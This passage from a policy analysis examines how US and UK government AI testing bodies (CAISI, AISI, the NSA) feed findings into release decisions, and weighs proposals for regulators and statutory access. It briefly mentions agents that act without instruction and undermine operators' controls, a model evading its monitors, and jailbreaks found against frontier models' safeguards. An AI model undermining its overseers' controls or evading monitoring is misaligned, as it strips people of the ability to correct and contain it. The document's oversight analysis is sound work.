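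The framework's secrecy is a bigger problem for those who were not briefed. A small company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the participants or the reasons for any decision.

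Secrecy also affects AISI. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Such a restriction would be consistent with the White House's reported request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their newest models from AISI, but that request could equally have been a separate decision.

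### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government had influenced at least one release before the framework was complete. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The article cites an Axios report that on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

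This is good evidence that the government delayed the general release. OpenAI said so at the time, and the delay of about two weeks was against its commercial interest. It is much weaker evidence that a test result contributed to the delay. OpenAI said in its statement that it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government, but it did not mention any finding that led to the request. It is also unclear whether CAISI examined the models, or what satisfied the officials who let the launch go ahead.

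OpenAI could lawfully have refused, so the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes a little too far in calling the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". But a refusal would have come two weeks after the Commerce Department had effectively taken a competitor's best model off the market. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

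Reddy (2026) writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. He is not quite right about the mechanism, because the Fable 5 order rested on other law. But that order made the request to another developer much harder to refuse, and neither company could look up a standard and check whether it had met it.

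### What stopped at CAISI

CAISI lost a director before the new order took any work away from it. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he started leading the centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, AP reported, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since.

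People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, which Trump had signed about a week earlier. The White House also had CAISI remove its May announcement of new testing agreements.

The sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, which had worked with CAISI's staff for years, lobbied to preserve the centre's power. Analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about security officials slowing their releases. David Sacks worried instead that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

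CAISI stopped issuing public assessments of particular models, but it continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies. It also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic repaired them. One result still became public after the instruction, from the joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. AP's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad.

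CAISI also continued to write guidance, and on 16 October it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, ExecutiveGov reported. It developed them with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre, and drew on its own experience of testing frontier models. The practices are meant for cases in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operators' controls. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

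The guidance shows that CAISI can still publish and that the NSA works with it. But general advice on incidents does not replace the assessments. A hospital deciding whether to let an agent into its network would learn from the guidance how to respond if the agent misbehaved, but not how often a particular model misbehaves.

The assessments were reportedly halted because the order was being implemented. The framework was complete by early August, but the assessments had not resumed by November. AP reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, and there appears to be no public answer.

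On 8 November AP reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials and did not name the office. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department, so reporting informally could mean anything from giving regular briefings to taking instructions.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House can order the Treasury or the NSA to respond to a finding, which NIST's director cannot, so a serious result might get a faster response. But a White House office could also bury a result that embarrassed a company the president favoured. Outsiders had some chance of noticing a missing assessment while CAISI was publishing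 them, but now they would have no reason to expect one.

### Whether the NSA should set the threshold and apply it

Under section 3, the NSA helps build the benchmarks and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

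If the NSA wrongly designates a model, the developer may lose up to a month and some control over who gets the model first. Wrongly clearing a model is probably worse, because section 3 then gives officials no access to it, and attackers may be the first to find out what it can do. That mistake is also less likely to come to light, since the developer has little reason to complain about it.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving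 cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before the government authorises it.

How much this would help depends on what the assessors may question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA examines 100 models that it should designate and wrongly clears ten, five because its staff ran the tests badly and five because the threshold was too high. Assessors who rerun the tests and catch 60% of the bad runs would reduce the errors to seven. If they could also challenge the threshold, with the same rate of success, only four errors would remain. Assessors who must accept the NSA's threshold would therefore miss much of what worries Liu.

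The research centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed and security clearance. But a centre that hopes to renew its contract may hesitate to tell its sponsor that a threshold is badly wrong.

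There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the NSA's role but accepts that classification stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A public benchmark would also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold.

Having a single agency decide also has advantages. The NSA knows more than most agencies about how foreign hackers work, and much of what it knows is secret. If two agencies could both designate models, they might disagree and leave the developer unsure what to do. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had to deal with five offices and could not tell what would satisfy them all. Having one director decide also makes it clear who is responsible for a bad decision.

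But section 3 would not have spared Anthropic that experience. The order puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are covered, but no single official decides on release, and Commerce can still restrict a model the NSA has cleared.

The case for secrecy is also weaker for the rest of the process than for the benchmarks. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, and points to a precedent in export control. For decades the government has classified its assessment methods but published simple thresholds, such as the key length of an encryption product, so a company could tell from its own product whether the rules applied.

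AI has no exact equivalent, because a developer cannot look up a model's hacking ability on a specification sheet. Someone has to test it, and the government wants to keep the test secret. De Mooy suggests a public measure of computing power or capability as a first screen. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, so a screen based on it would catch some harmless models and could miss an efficient dangerous one. Even so, a small developer would know from the screen when to contact the NSA, which the order does not make clear now.

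Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would give adversaries very little help. Liu wants NIST to write those criteria with the NSA and CISA, and to base them on what an organisation does. Choosing partners is also the part of the process most open to favouritism, because early access to a strong model is valuable and there is no public test of who deserves it. Juan Londoño, a Cato analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration.

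Congress could check the NSA's work without making the benchmarks public. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose investigators tested the four chatbots. The NSA could report how many models it examined, how many it designated, and how often its director overruled the staff. Investigators with security clearances could rerun a sample of the tests.

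### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the administration added two more arrangements, neither of which gives CAISI a stated role. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the first, a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of control the companies accepted. Each company monitors its models during training and use for problems in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the company's board then reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The law firm found no formal enforcement mechanism in the pact, which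 Trump called "morally binding".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first committee meetings by then.

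Under the accord, the auditor reports findings to the company's directors. Unlike CAISI, the directors can order a repair or delay a launch, but they also answer to shareholders who may want the product on sale. The published terms do not require anyone to tell the government. If an auditor discovered that a model was evading its monitors, CAISI might learn of it only if the company chose to tell it.

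Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing has if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators. CAISI could check these evaluators' work by rerunning a few audits each year. The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

The second arrangement is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has no obvious representative among the leaders.

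Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the Force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. CAISI's private test results would be an obvious source of evidence for the report, if the Force asks for them.

The FTC may matter more to developers than the Force's coordinating role. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders and has opened an investigation into several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel testimony and documents, a power CAISI lacks. If a company told customers that a model was safe while holding government test results that suggested otherwise, those results could become evidence of deception. It is not yet clear from the investigation whether the FTC will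 treat safety claims this way, and it would be acting after the model's release.

### Bills to make CAISI permanent

Representative Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would make it harder for an executive order or an informal instruction to redirect CAISI. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since it cleared committee in June. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if this bill or the related Senate bill has not passed both chambers by then, its sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

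The House bill would give the centre's director a legal route to the National Security Council, so officials could not exclude the centre from the process simply by leaving it out of a memo. But the NSA would still designate covered models. The bill would not necessarily bring back public assessments of American models, because the centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided. Assessments of open-weight models would be easier to resume because CAISI can download the models itself.

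Other proposals would put duties on developers. The Congressional Research Service lists H.R. 6356, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act, according to De Mooy, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. CAISI's findings have never been subject to such a duty, although this one would apply only after an incident had occurred.

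## How findings reach decisions in the United Kingdom government

AISI passes its findings to many parts of the British government, but none of them has a clear power to stop a release. When Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised this with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 8 July 2026, Narayan replied, "We cannot stop those models," according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). By contrast, the US Commerce Secretary took a model offline, though it is unclear whether he relied on CAISI's work.

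### Who receives a finding and what they can do

The UK government said in 2023 that AISI would share its findings with policymakers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public. It also said AISI would keep the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the science department, informed about the most advanced systems. These were statements of intent, and no law requires AISI to report a dangerous result to anyone or requires the recipient to respond.

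AISI usually reports its findings to the developer first. The developer can lawfully repair the fault, release the model anyway, or do both. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 are still the best-documented decisions that AISI's findings have influenced. But AISI can't always confirm that a repair worked. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but, as Maynard pointed out, they could not verify whether the final configuration was effective.

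Ministers can set AISI's priorities and budget, propose laws and put pressure on a company, but they cannot order a developer to hold back a model on the grounds that AISI has found a flaw in it. Narayan joined the cabinet after Andy Burnham became prime minister in summer 2026. In October he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no way to enforce this.

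The closest thing to a ministerial decision based on AISI's findings is a package of measures announced on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were working on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, and the government would look at how to identify and report near misses. AISI had disclosed such an incident in its own tests that summer, but OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed others, and the Cabinet Office did not credit any particular finding.

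The government also promised AISI an extra £120 million before the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is a large sum for a body with an annual budget of roughly $80 million. Again, no minister appears to have attributed the decision to a specific AISI result.

The NCSC can do more with a finding, although it is not a regulator either. Narayan told MPs that AISI shares its understanding of models with the NCSC and the national security agencies so they can reduce the risks to critical infrastructure. If AISI learns before a release that a model can take over a well-defended network, the NCSC can urge hospitals and power companies to strengthen their systems, which helps whether or not the developer delays the launch.

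The clearest public example came in December, when the NCSC commented on GPT-6.2 Astra's success in AISI's hardest cyber range. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier, so the public warning came late. The NCSC may have warned some organisations privately before then.

Existing regulators have enforcement powers, but few of these cover what AISI tests. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited competition law, which covers algorithms that collude to fix prices, and the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to manage harmful content. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, said she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias that concerned her and doubted the framework would deal with it.

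AISI has concentrated on security risks since 2025. If its staff find that a model is dangerously good at hacking or chemistry, neither the competition authority nor Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, has an obvious reason to act. No regulator appears to have taken enforcement action based on an AISI finding.

In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister answered that some of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief. This was a reasonable answer about punishing offences, but Dodds was asking how to prevent them, and a test of hacking skill would not have done that either.

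Parliament can question ministers, make recommendations and change the law. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused AISI access to its models before release. Ministers do not appear to have published such a list. MPs have since used AISI's unfinished work as evidence against the voluntary system. Maynard cited the short testing window for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said that Britain depended on the Americans to get safety right. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

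### What AISI publishes and what it holds back

The public can act only on what AISI or a developer publishes. AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organisations, so most potential users could read the assessment before they could get access to the model. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published its report on simulated supply-chain attacks 25 days after the release began.

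AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests to describe how the most advanced systems were changing. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, the report found that safeguards were getting better but that protection varied between companies. This can help a minister decide how urgent the problem is, but a hospital choosing between two products would need to know which had weaker protection.

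AISI's 2026 posts are more specific. They name models, give the number of runs and describe errors in AISI's own tests. On 1 October AISI also published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations after the July incidents, and of the work that remained.

Much of AISI's detailed work stays private. The public knows about its 2025 reports to OpenAI mainly through the company's summary. AISI has good reasons to withhold working jailbreaks and secret information about weapons. It may also have agreed to protect developers' commercial information.

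It is unclear who decides what AISI publishes. In the founding paper, the government said AISI would "appropriately share its findings", but it set no deadline and did not name an official to judge what was appropriate. AISI is part of government, so ministers could presumably prevent publication, and the private access agreements may give developers a say. When a developer publishes AISI's results in its own system card, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, the developer controls the date and the surrounding explanation.

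### The argument for a regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its case for a dedicated AI regulator on 13 July 2026, five days after Narayan's evidence to MPs. It praised AISI's technical ability but said AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action, which left a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the proposed regulator would be able to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when harm was identified.

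A regulator with these powers could have given AISI another two weeks to finish its attack on Fable 5's safeguards. It could have required Anthropic to show, before launch, how quickly it detected jailbreaks. When Amazon found its bypass, the regulator could have demanded the report and asked AISI to try the technique on harder problems.

The institute is right about release decisions, but AISI's private reports led to repairs. Developers might have contested more of those findings if each one could have led to enforcement.

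In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed plan in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The MPs listed ten gaps in the British system, including no agreed risk thresholds, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. They noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ", as the assessments of GPT-6 Astra did.

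The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could require independent verification of a safety claim, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Any material change to a model's capabilities or safeguards by its developer would require a new assessment.

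The committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. Under its plan, companies would no longer set the thresholds or judge whether they have met them, and AISI would have no part in deciding how much risk is tolerable. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, but ministers do not have to accept its advice. By convention they reply to such reports within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027.

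### The government's defence of voluntary testing

Narayan mainly argued in July that Britain should judge the system by its results. He said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He attributed this access to AISI's technical ability and said he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained access through a legal requirement. He did not rule out legislation but wanted evidence that it would work better.

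This argument has some merit, because a law cannot create the expertise that makes AISI useful to developers. But if other countries had barely tried compulsion, their lack of success is weak evidence that it would fail. Narayan also described Britain's access as "very tenuous", which soon proved accurate. He had told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from the three companies, but in September Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly released several that it had not tested.

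Access has since resumed. The Cabinet Office said on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The episode gives each side some support. Negotiation restored access within weeks, without a law, but several models went on sale in the meantime, and the US Government's involvement suggests that the developers' goodwill was not enough.

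In early August, before this interruption, Narayan told Sandle of Reuters that if regulation came to seem useful for securing testing, "of course, we will look at it". eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) noted that the government had still not committed to replacing the voluntary system.

Narayan also argues that controlling releases cannot be enough, because developers in China publish capable open-weight models and Britain has no legal power over them. He therefore told MPs that the country needed to become more resilient. In September he repeated that countries must build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

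This is a good argument for protecting hospitals and power grids but a weaker one against controlling the release of closed models, since even a short delay could give hospitals and grid operators time to fix their systems. Maynard had pressed Narayan on a government report, which AISI helped to write, warning of "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan called that scenario improbable but serious. His response was more research, investment and resilience, none of which would stop a particular model.

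Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared today's task with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws had done little for children in the mills because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison supports his emphasis on expertise, and AISI has over a hundred technical staff, while the inspectorate began with four inspectors. But AISI has no equivalent of the inspectors' power to enter a mill without the owner's permission.

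### New powers in the cyber bill

By autumn 2026 ministers were seeking powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services and their suppliers. The Commons had passed it on 16 June, and a Lords committee examined it in early September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were separately exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A power to restrict access could allow a minister, acting as adjudicator, to turn an AISI finding into a binding decision.

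The plans announced on 12 October were much vaguer. In the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that incident reporting might apply only to victims of an attack, such as hospitals, and not to AI companies.

A week later the government went further and tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), apparently writing about the same amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a more dramatic account, in which ministers would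 have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause may give ministers wide powers whose practical effect depends on regulations that nobody has written yet. Smith opposes the clause and emphasises how far it could reach, while the government had reason to stress its modest purpose.

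According to Smith, the power would work through supply chains. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. That would probably cover the most popular models, but it would be an awkward basis for testing before release, when no energy company is using the model yet. The Commons business committee evidently did not think the clause had settled the matter, because three weeks after the government tabled the amendment, it approved a report that still listed powers of access and powers to halt deployment among the missing safeguards.

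### Three possible designs

The British debate is largely about whether to keep the present arrangement, give AISI a legal right to test models, or create a regulator that uses AISI's evidence.

| Design | Who judges a safety claim | What it could cost in trust | What it could cost in speed | Reach over a developer based abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | The developer | Little, though AISI may avoid harsh criticism to keep its access | No formal delay, but tests may start late or remain unfinished | None without consent |
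| AISI with statutory access | The developer, unless Parliament also gives AISI the power to decide | Developers may share only what the law requires | A fixed testing period could delay launches | Possible for companies that sell in Britain; weak for others |
| Separate regulator using AISI's evidence | The regulator, within limits that ministers set | Developers may fear that anything they tell AISI will reach the regulator | Probably the most, since a decision and perhaps an appeal follow the tests | The same, with the added threat of a ban from the British market |

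A statutory right of access could stop a developer from withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, but AISI's staff would still need a way to judge when the evidence was good enough. Parliament would also have to define what a developer must hand over. eWeek raises the question of whether a test should cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and permission to run programs. A law that covered only the model could leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous, but one that covered every combination of tools would be impossible to carry out.

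A separate regulator would let AISI concentrate on testing, but the regulator's staff would need enough expertise to recognise weak evidence from AISI, and it might compete with AISI for the same few specialists. Developers' trust in AISI would depend largely on what it had to pass on to the regulator. AISI could give developers a fixed period to repair flaws, as security researchers do for software, and then send the regulator a formal report of any serious flaws that remained. Developers would then have a reason to admit problems early, while they could still fix them without penalty.

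Some delay may be worth accepting, though its length is hard to estimate. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no compulsory testing of frontier models, so the 7% must have other causes, such as other laws or commercial choices. The figures therefore don't show how much delay a British testing law would add.

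The Commons business committee says that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London but has an American parent company. A British law could still apply to foreign companies that sell to British customers, and the government could threaten to exclude those that disobeyed from the British market.

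That threat would give the law more force if testing were fast, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer earns £5 billion a year from a model, 4% of it in Britain, and loses any sales it would have made during a delay. If a British test held up the worldwide launch for 30 days, the developer would lose about £411 million. If it refused the test and Britain shut it out for a year, it would lose only £200 million, so it would refuse. If the test took five days, the worldwide delay would cost about £68 million, and obeying would be cheaper.

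The developer might also launch on time elsewhere and delay only the British release, which would cost it about £16 million over the 30-day test. This would satisfy a law that required testing before a British release, but foreign attackers could use the model during the test while British defenders had no access to it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to general-purpose models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. These powers cover any company, wherever it is based, that places a model on the EU market, which is much larger than Britain's.

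A British order could also conflict with an American one. As worded, the June order on Fable 5 covered AISI's British testers. If British law had required Anthropic to give them access that week, the company might have had to break one country's law to obey the other's. Parliament cannot remove that risk by itself, because Britain would need an agreement with Washington on access for its testers. The Commons business committee wants ministers to publish objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access.
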